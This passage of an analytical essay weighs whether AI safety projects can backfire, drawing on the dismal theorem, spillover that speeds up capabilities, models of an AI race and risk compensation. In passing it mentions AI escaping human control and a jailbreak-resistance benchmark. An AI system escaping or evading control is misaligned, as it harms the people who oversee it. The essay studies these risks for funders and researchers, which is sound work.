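Economists argued over a similar problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up now for one more unit of consumption in a future that climate change may have ruined. The poorer that future is, the more the extra unit is worth. With the utility function he used and a typical degree of risk aversion, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and the value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

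If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve and economists know how wide the curve is, extreme poverty is so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite. But economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and once they allow for errors in the estimate, the bell curve becomes a Student's t distribution. The middle looks almost the same, but the tails now shrink the way a Pareto tail does. As disasters get worse, their probability falls too slowly to make up for the rising value of an extra unit, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the average finite.

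Weitzman doesn't think anyone should take the infinity literally. He removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he links to how much people would pay to avoid a small chance of the end of civilisation. His "dismal theorem" is that the average grows without limit as that amount increases. For example, if the minimum is about a thousandth of present consumption, people should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. He argues that such a cap only replaces infinity with a very large number, whose size depends on a limit nobody understands.

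He applied the theorem to climate change using a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance above 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but thought that fuzzy probabilities of disaster were a reason for more concern. He also thought that an analyst who ignores the tail has to explain why it doesn't matter.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economics of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, though he accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions. He developed his objections in a draft the following year.

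One objection is that the theorem holds only if losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing everything is infinitely bad, they should pay at any nonzero chance of impact, even one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention costs too much, so he prefers to treat the harm as extremely large but finite.

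He also looked for the fat tail in data. Antarctic ice records going back 400,000 years suggested to him that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, and such a limit is enough to stop the theorem from applying. He then examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including Liberia's 89 percent fall between 1984 and 1994. He estimated tail exponents of roughly 2.3 to 4.5 for such declines, including some from a second dataset, and judged these tails too thin for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion.

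This evidence is weaker for a global catastrophe than for a national one, because no country since 1950 has been through a global collapse. When Liberia's economy collapsed, other countries could still trade with it, send aid and take in refugees.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) conceded that Nordhaus had a valid point in principle about how to combine climate studies, but wrote that a 2 percent chance of extreme warming would still disturb him. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so if the function gives absurd answers in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results are open to doubt as well. Weitzman cared more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics, a position he repeated in Weitzman (2011).

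Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less than it sounds. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events are sometimes very important and concluded only that nobody had yet found the "loaded gun". Both listed other dangers to which the argument might apply, including "runaway computer systems" (Weitzman) and "robotic enslavement" (Nordhaus).

### Should the threshold ever be zero?

Nordhaus's most useful point for someone judging a safety project is that the dismal theorem contains no policies. It describes how bad the future might be, but a decision depends on the difference an action makes. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, the harm they would do has no bearing on how much to spend on stopping asteroids. Likewise, an evaluator could believe that AI threatens infinite expected harm and still give the password test a harm ratio of 1, because the test might not affect the worst outcomes, or might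 raise or lower their probability by similar amounts.

The threshold is zero only if the project's average harm is infinite and its average benefit is finite. That is hard to defend for a project meant to reduce a catastrophic risk. If the worst outcomes are bad enough to make the average harm infinite, lowering their probability even slightly is infinitely valuable. The evaluator then has to subtract infinity from infinity, and because the result is undefined, it can't justify rejecting the project. Weitzman raised a version of this difficulty when he asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of nuclear power or geoengineering. He also asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admitted that he didn't know the full answer.

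With a cap, the threshold is always above zero, and the practical question is how much the choice of cap matters. Nordhaus suggests a way to check, using earthquake building codes as an example. Planners might first set the code for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent annual chance, then lower the cutoff to 0.1 percent, then to 0.01 percent. If the best code soon stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps changing without limit, there is no best code, and the dismal theorem applies.

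An evaluator can test the Pareto example by raising the cap. At an exponent of 1, caps of a thousand, a million and a billion times the minimum give break-even probabilities of 20, 12 and 8 percent. A project with a 5 percent chance of doing harm is worthwhile at all three caps, so the evaluator doesn't need to settle how bad the worst outcome could be. A project with a 15 percent chance stops being worthwhile once the cap exceeds about 31,000 times the minimum, so it fails at the two higher caps. Anyone who wants to fund it has to argue for a lower cap or a thinner tail. At an exponent of 0.5, even the 5 percent project fails at the smallest of these caps. If the exponent might be that low, some funders would prefer a rule for avoiding ruin to a calculation of averages.

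The argument for a thinner tail has to rest on knowledge of the project. Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about the climate because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, while nobody has seen the effects of releasing this much greenhouse gas this quickly. Safety projects differ in the same way. A research group that gives its password test to one company can point to a limit on how far a mistake could spread. A group that publishes a method for drawing out dangerous capabilities would find it much harder to show that the worst outcomes are too rare to matter.

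## Speeding up AI development: spillover and races

A published method for drawing out dangerous capabilities can help developers build more powerful models sooner, even if nobody misuses it. The simulated office from the password test is a milder case. Testers can use it to catch a model stealing passwords, but a company could also use it to train models to do office work. Making the office more realistic makes it more useful for both testing and training.

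Capabilities spillover can speed up AI development even if everybody reads a safety project's results correctly. Misplaced confidence can also hasten a release, but only if somebody misreads a result.

### A cost that often comes with success

In the two-outcome model, a project either helps or backfires. Spillover fits this model badly because a project that helps often speeds up AI development too. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A funder who used the chance of any acceleration as the probability of harm, and assumed the harm was as large as the benefit, would reject a lot of useful work.

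It is simpler to treat acceleration as a cost that the project incurs whether or not it works. Suppose a project has a probability $p$ of removing $B$ points of risk and brings powerful AI $d$ days closer, and each year of lost preparation adds $v$ points of risk. Its expected value is

$$pB - \frac{d}{365}\,v$$

If the project has a 20 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 point, the expected benefit is 0.02 point. If speeding up AI by a year adds 1 point of risk, the project breaks even when it speeds up AI by about seven days. At two weeks, it would do more harm than good on average, even if nothing went wrong.

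The limit is higher if the project speeds up AI only when it works, as with a training method that has no effect unless developers adopt it. The expected value is then $p\,(B - dv/365)$, and the project breaks even at about 36 days however likely it is to succeed. By contrast, a programme that trains twenty researchers, half of whom then take jobs building more powerful models, speeds up AI even if the other half achieve nothing.

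The break-even formula still gives the right answer if the evaluator applies it strictly. At four days of acceleration, the project adds 0.011 point of risk if it fails and removes 0.089 point if it works. The probability of harm is the probability of failure, 80 percent. The harm ratio is 0.12, which puts the threshold at 89 percent, so the project passes. But few funders would be comfortable approving a project with an 80 percent chance of doing harm, and that description hides how small the harm is.

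### How much harm a lost year does

The figure of 1 point a year is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Effect of losing a year | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|
| Adds 10 points of risk | 18 hours |
| Adds 1 point | 7 days |
| Adds 0.1 point | 73 days |
| No effect | No limit |
| Removes 1 point | No limit, and 7 days of acceleration double the project's value |

Someone who thinks a lost year has a 60 percent chance of adding 1 point and a 40 percent chance of removing 1 point should use the weighted average, an increase of 0.2 points. The project then breaks even at about 36 days.

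People who think that speed does harm usually argue that safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability for safety research before better ones replace them. Fierce competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

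Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much an extra month would reduce the risk when three companies race through the scenario used earlier, an 18-month final stage of development with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.083, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 2.2 points. Speeding up development by about seven hours would therefore cancel the benefit of a project expected to reduce that chance by 0.02 point. Gan presents the inputs as an illustration rather than an estimate, and the figure applies only to the final stage, since a day lost years earlier may matter much less.

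Gan's model can also support the opposite conclusion. In the model, danger comes partly from training stronger systems with unknown properties and partly from using powerful systems at all. If all the danger came from use, at a rate that only safety research could change, going slower would only prolong the exposure. This assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because an AI still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues past that point, reaching it sooner helps less.

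Another argument that speeding up AI is harmless is that delay now may cause a sudden jump later. If researchers hold back a method that makes AI more useful, people will underestimate what AI can do, invest less, and then catch up quickly when they realise their mistake. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If he is right, spillover that speeds up progress today does little harm, as long as it doesn't shorten that later period.

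### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano was defending his own research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that would score well. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a first step towards supervising systems whose actions people can't easily judge. Colleagues later used it in products, including the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following January.

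That month Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argued that the work had been worth doing. He wrote that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until the basic solutions are in use, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He thought the harm was small because safety researchers were a small fraction of the people improving AI, and because others would have developed the method once it became commercially important. In a footnote added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

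One commenter on the post thought this was far too low. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. In the commenter's view, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released much earlier, and in the meantime no other capabilities-focused company had built its own version except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

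The two then tried to agree on how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI development. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 percent of all investment in AI, on the critic's broad definition, and estimated a speedup of one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. If losing a year adds 1 point of risk, the release added 0.02 to 0.08 point by Christiano's estimate and 0.15 to 0.31 point by the critic's. Attributing half of the critic's range to RLHF gives about 0.08 to 0.15 point, compared with roughly 0.01 point for Christiano's estimate of a few days.

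Most of the gap comes from different views of what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thought that a free, convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF, and that a model trained on examples of good conversations would have caused a similar stir. He had seen only modest differences in comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on highly rated answers and one trained with RLHF. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, which apparently lacked RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. But the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF was someone's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. A third commenter had chatted with both an earlier model and ChatGPT and found ChatGPT much better.

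Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no effect, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. Both points are right, but the first also limits the benefit. If commercial researchers would have produced RLHF two years later, the safety work that built on it also came only two years early, so an evaluator who counts only the head start as a harm can't count the whole method as a benefit.

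These estimates are participants' unmeasured guesses about their own field. A few days seems low for work that contributed to such a successful product, while 16 weeks seems plausible only if rivals would have been slow to notice an obvious commercial opportunity. Even the lower end of the critic's range is well above the seven-day limit in the example, but RLHF's expected benefit may also have been far larger than 0.02 point.

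### Safety scores that rise with capability

Evaluators could estimate spillover better if they knew which kinds of safety work overlap most with making AI more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for that overlap in the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety. They gave each of a few dozen language models a capability score, the single measure that best captured how the models differed on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. This score explained about 71 percent of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

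| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists tricks written by people to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
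| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, several safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem, which lets a company present a larger model as a safety achievement. They also found that plausible arguments about which topics were separate from capability predicted the measured correlations poorly.

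A correlation between safety scores and capability across models doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI. Larger models may do better on tests of ethical knowledge even if no safety researcher helped make them larger. But a team trying to raise a score that has an 80 percent correlation with capability can succeed by doing capability research, so its funder has good reason to ask about spillover. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because if scaling up models will fix a problem anyway, solving it early helps only until then. Work on problems that get worse with capability, such as flattery or knowledge of weapons, doesn't have that drawback.

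People in the field now worry about spillover from interpretability and evaluations too. The correlations don't cover interpretability, because Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. A tool that shows why a model makes unsafe choices might also show why it makes mistakes in arithmetic, and developers would want to fix both. The danger with evaluations is that developers will treat a test as a target. Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as an implicit competition for developers.

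Nobody has estimated how many days sooner AI advances would arrive because of spillover or races. Until someone does, a project's details are a better guide to this risk than its field is. For example, the group with the simulated office could keep the environment private and publish only the rate at which models steal passwords, which would give developers much less to train on.

### A model of a race

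Spillover speeds up existing developers. A project can also change how many developers there are and how hard they compete. It may bring in a new company, persuade an investor to put another $10 billion into AI, or convince a government that a rival is about to win. Every developer may then hurry, including those that never read the project's results.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between zero and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

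A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. With $n$ teams, each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning rather than losing is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, at

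$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The chance of disaster rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls as capability becomes more important relative to taking risks.

The other cases have longer formulas. The table shows the chance of disaster when $\mu = 2$, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

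| Teams | Nobody knows any capability ($e$ = 1) | Each team knows its own ($e$ = 1) | Everyone knows everyone's ($e$ = 1) | Everyone knows everyone's ($e$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% | 45% |

When all teams know each other's capability and enmity is at its highest, a third team adds about 11 percentage points of risk. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

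In a model of an AI race, teams that know nothing about any team's capability are always the safest. When enmity between teams is high, those that know every team's capability are usually the most dangerous. If the two leading teams learn that they are close, the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead. An evaluation that ranks companies by capability could therefore do harm even if it is accurate.

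### Adding luck to the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, with capability, safety and enmity defined much as before, but a state with score $k_1$ beats one with score $k_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

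where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time when $m$ is 2 and 88 percent when $m$ is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads matter a lot. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ is above 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. A published ranking of AI companies could therefore reduce competition in a race whose outcome depends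 largely on luck.

They also consider a race in which either state's tests can cause a disaster, even if that state loses. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears all the disadvantages of being careful but gets only part of the benefit. AI development probably resembles this version more than the original, since a company that isn't in the lead can still lose control of a model.

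Their historical examples suggest that mistaken beliefs about rivals can matter as much as true ones. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A safety project that exaggerates how close a rival is to dangerous AI, perhaps to make a government take the risk seriously, could speed up AI development in the same way.

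Other models suggest that helping a careful company catch up may do harm. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies which bring developers closer together encourage them to cut corners if safety measures reduce performance a lot, but not if the reduction is small. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar result for states that are only moderately hostile. The state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

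All these models leave out a lot. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every developer knows that disaster is possible and wants to avoid it, and nobody can join or leave the race partway through. The percentages in the table depend on values of $\mu$ and $e$ that nobody knows how to measure for real companies. The models are useful for showing whether a new competitor or a new piece of information may raise or lower the risk, but much less useful for estimating the size of the change.

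### Founding a laboratory to make AI safer

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried that AI could escape human control. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written about the danger before most AI researchers took it seriously. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop the technology alone. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

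Besides fearing disaster, the founders wanted to do the science, and their investors expected a return. But the fear seems to have influenced who started these companies and when, and the later two were partly responses to the earlier ones. People who fear that somebody careless will build AI first have a reason to build it themselves, and their company then becomes a rival for others to fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had encouraged work on the atomic bomb because he feared a German one, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

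In the race models, going from one serious developer to three would usually do a lot of harm. The real effect depends on what the founders and others would have done otherwise. Some founders might have worked at Google and made it faster, or more careful. Other people might have started similar companies a year or two later, with less interest in safety. Christiano wrote in the RLHF discussion that the best argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people were involved in training language models at all, rather than RLHF itself. That seems fair, because a company can go on hiring, raising money and provoking rivals for decades, while a single method brings forward something that others would probably have found.

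The founders could also have done a lot of good. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky described three ways a leading company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out rules that a regulator could later impose on everyone, and gather evidence about what the most advanced models can do. A company that can affect the whole field can do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and whether the three foundings did more good than harm is an open question.

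### Would withdrawal slow the field?

Karnofsky rejected the idea that AI companies all want to slow down but can't trust one another to do it. He said too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, they would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. If everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from building AI, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", mostly because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the withdrawal would be bad overall because safety work would be lost too.

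The number of people trying to build such systems gives him some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A theoretical result also supports him. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit every developer equally does not affect each one's choice about whether to move first, so the fear of losing decides that choice.

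One reply is that a slight slowdown may be worth a lot. Suppose the withdrawal Karnofsky imagined would delay powerful AI by three months. If a year's delay reduces risk by 1 point, the people who stay must together reduce it by more than 0.25 points to justify staying, which doesn't sound hard for hundreds of researchers. If three months' delay reduces risk by 6 or 7 points, as Gan's figure for the final stage would suggest, they must reduce it by more than that.

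Gan also disagrees about how rivals would respond. In his model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all the companies together, its rivals slow down too, though only partway. Adding a company makes each of the others race harder, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same. Whether rivals slow down depends on how the market rewards the winner, and in some versions of the model they don't. Still, AI development may be slower with one fewer competitor for reasons other than a loss of talent.

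Some AI company leaders also describe the problem that Karnofsky denies. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who objects that a company may lose its lead to a rival if it slows its research. If several leaders would slow down under a rule that bound everyone, the problem is at least partly one of coordination, and a company that races makes such a rule harder to agree on.

In Gan's model, that rule lengthens the final stage from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario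 in which every company responds to incentives in the same way. If Karnofsky is right that some companies don't believe in the danger, those companies would have little reason to accept the rule voluntarily.

Karnofsky's claim is also about the present. If every safety-minded person had left in 2025, AI might well have slowed only slightly, because by then plenty of other people had money, staff and a reason to race. But some of them joined the race because of companies that safety-minded people had helped to found. So even if Karnofsky is right about leaving, his argument doesn't show that founding those companies had little effect.

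### Small frequent harms and rare large ones

For an ordinary safety paper or test, a low harm ratio for spillover is reasonable, often well below 1, though the probability of harm may be high. The tail is fairly thin, because a method can speed up progress by no more than the time others would have taken to find it. In the dispute over RLHF, the highest estimate implied about 0.3 point of harm from ChatGPT as a whole, counting each year of acceleration as 1 point. The evaluator's main task is to estimate how many days of acceleration the work causes and how much each day matters. A long search for a realistic $q$ would add little.

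Races are a reason to expect a high harm ratio and a fat tail. Suppose the earlier project, which has a 20 percent chance of removing 0.1 point of risk, also has a small chance of bringing a new competitor into the field. If the competitor adds 11.5 points of risk, as the third team does in the table, the harm ratio is 115, and the project stops being worthwhile once the chance of adding a competitor exceeds about one in 570. A sixth team would add about 4.5 points, which raises the limit to about one in 220.

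A password test is unlikely to inspire anybody to found an AI company, so its funder can probably ignore that risk. A grant to a new laboratory, or a programme that introduces ambitious engineers to investors, may be almost certain to add a competitor. A harm ratio of 115 would rule out such projects, but it compares the harm from a new company with the benefit from a small test. If a careful laboratory could remove 10 points of risk by spreading better safety practices, its harm ratio would be nearer 1, and the funder would have to judge whether the laboratory was more likely to improve the race than to intensify it.

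## False reassurance and riskier behaviour

A safety project can also raise the risk just by making a developer more confident that its models are safe, even if it helps no one build a stronger model and brings in no competitor.

Suppose a company adds a safeguard that stops its AI office assistant from reading other people's passwords. If the safeguard works, the managers may let the assistant run the payroll as well. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they believe a system has become safer. The managers are right about the safeguard, but the overall risk may still be higher than before. If the safeguard fails half the time and the managers think it always works, their confidence is false reassurance. They may hand over the payroll in this case too, and they will be taking a bigger risk than they realise.

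Better information can correct false reassurance. It does nothing about risk compensation by people who already have their facts right.

### A developer that chooses how far to go

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of risk compensation by a single AI developer, with no rivals to race against. Outsiders do an amount $S$ of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to release, $C$. The probability that everyone survives is

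$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

so capability lowers the chance of survival and safety work raises it. The developer's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and $C + L$ if everyone survives, where $L$ is the value of life without the new system. Its expected payoff is therefore

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+L)$$

To find the best choice of $C$, take the derivative and set it to zero:

$$e^{-C/S}\left(1 - \frac{C+L}{S}\right) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = S - L$$

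If $S$ is less than $L$, the developer releases nothing. Otherwise, the chance of survival is $e^{-(1 - L/S)}$. If $L$ is positive, this chance falls as $S$ rises, so more safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

With $L = 1$, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 47 percent. The developer chooses the level of capability at which one more unit would raise the payoff by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of survival. Doubling the safety work halves the percentage loss in survival, so the developer adds capability until the percentage gain in payoff has halved too, which happens when $C + L$ has doubled from 2 to 4. Since $L$ is still 1, capability triples from 1 to 3, which outweighs the doubled safety work. If the developer thought life without the system was as bad as a catastrophe, $L$ would be zero, and the chance of survival would stay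 at 37 percent however much safety work anyone did.

All this assumes that the developer can make its system as capable as it likes. A real company is limited by its money, chips and ideas. If it is already going as fast as it can, extra safety work cannot make it go faster.

| Safety work ($S$) | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | Survival, capability at most 3 | Survival, capability at most 1 |
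|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% | 88% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% | 94% |

With a limit of 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. With a limit of 3, the chance of survival falls at first and returns to 61 percent only when safety work has tripled from 2 to 6. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash than do now. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

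The size of the effect depends on the formula for survival, which Trammell chose because it is easy to differentiate. He also considers $1 - C^2/S$. With that formula and $L = 1$, increasing the safety work from 5 to 16 still backfires, but much less, lowering the chance of survival from 80 to 75 percent.

The safety project backfires only for someone who judges it by the chance of catastrophe. In the original example, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, because the developer gets a much more capable system in exchange for the extra danger. If everyone else valued that system as highly as the developer does, they would want the safety work too. People outside the company may well value the system less, since they are exposed to the danger but don't own stock in the company.

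### Adding a mistaken belief

The same model can show the effect of false reassurance. The developer chooses its capability based on how much safety work it believes people have done, but the chance of survival depends on how much they have actually done. With $L = 1$ and no limit on capability, there are four cases.

| | Developer believes $S$ = 2 | Developer believes $S$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ is really 2 | 61% | 22% |
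| $S$ is really 4 | 78% | 47% |

Going from the top left to the bottom right is pure risk compensation, and it lowers the chance of survival by 13 percentage points. Going from the top left to the top right is pure false reassurance, in which the developer believes the project has doubled the safety work when it has achieved nothing. This lowers the chance of survival by 38 points.

The best result comes from real safety work that the developer doesn't know about. That is hard to arrange, since a company usually has to adopt a safety method before the method does any good. But a company can adopt a method and still underrate it, which is one reason to make modest claims about safety research.

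The table also supports the strongest argument for evaluations. If a developer wrongly believes that $S$ is 4, a test that exposes the mistake raises the chance of survival from 22 to 61 percent without making any system safer. A misleading test can lower the chance of survival by the same amount.

If capability can't exceed 1 and the developer is already at that limit, the chance of survival is 61 percent in the top row and 78 percent in the bottom row, whatever the developer believes.

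### Are developers holding anything back?

One reader of Trammell's post objected that safety work can backfire in this way only if developers are showing "meaningful restraint", and said that they weren't. If companies are already moving as fast as they can and will continue to, safety work doesn't lead them to take more risk, so it is simply good.

Trammell largely agreed about the present. In 2024, AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so developers gave up little capability because of safety concerns. He expected this to change if a company could build a system with enormous potential benefits but a large risk of disaster. A sensible company would then hold back much of the capability it could build, and safety work that made it less afraid could greatly affect what it released.

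In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so at least one company was holding back a model. Fixing the problem that worried its researchers could lead OpenAI to release the model sooner. But halting one model is far from the extreme restraint in Trammell's example, and other companies may still be holding back very little.

An evaluator who doesn't know which situation a developer is in can use the break-even formula. In the example, doubling the safety work raises the chance of survival by 17 points if the developer is at its limit and lowers it by 13 points if the developer has room to respond. The harm ratio is 0.78, so the work is worth doing if the chance that the developer has room to respond is below 56 percent. That condition is fairly easy to meet today but could become harder to meet if companies grow more cautious.

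The reader who raised the objection also thought that, among restrained companies, the main danger would come from the one that expected the least risk. Much technical research helps people agree on how large the risk is, so it could restrain that company even while reassuring others. Trammell replied that, if so, worries about compensation are a reason to make sure safety research keeps helping people agree on the size of the risk.

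His model also suggests that making a system safer helps most if the company was going to release it anyway, and is most likely to backfire if the company was holding it back out of fear. Projects are also safer if the company will be slow to respond, since the risk is lower in the meantime. But the delay makes compensation hard to detect, because a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a method has learned very little about its long-run effect.

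### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the source of the argument about "legible" problems mentioned earlier, describes how good safety work can hasten a release even if everyone is right about what the work achieved. Leaders who are waiting for researchers to solve the problems they can see will release the system once those are solved, even though it still has hidden problems that are obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot.

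Dai's examples of visible problems include AI systems that would help terrorists build biological weapons if asked. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate because most readers will either not understand the example or not believe it is a problem. Dai later published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes mistakes in particular alignment proposals and dangers from how people and AI interact.

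Dai arrived at the argument after the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but felt bad about the news and at first could not explain why. Dai concluded that making hidden problems visible is almost as good as solving them, and that people should concentrate on doing so. The argument also implies that a research group can do good work on a hidden problem, persuade leaders to take it seriously, and then do harm by continuing to work on the solution.

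The logic is sound if leaders would wait, because no one would then release a system with the visible problem, and the problem would never cause a catastrophe. Solving it sooner would only shorten the wait. Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if they had been shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

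Dai answered that the argument then applies to a smaller set of problems that are likely to delay a release. This keeps the logic sound but weakens the argument considerably, because a researcher now has to know which problems those are.

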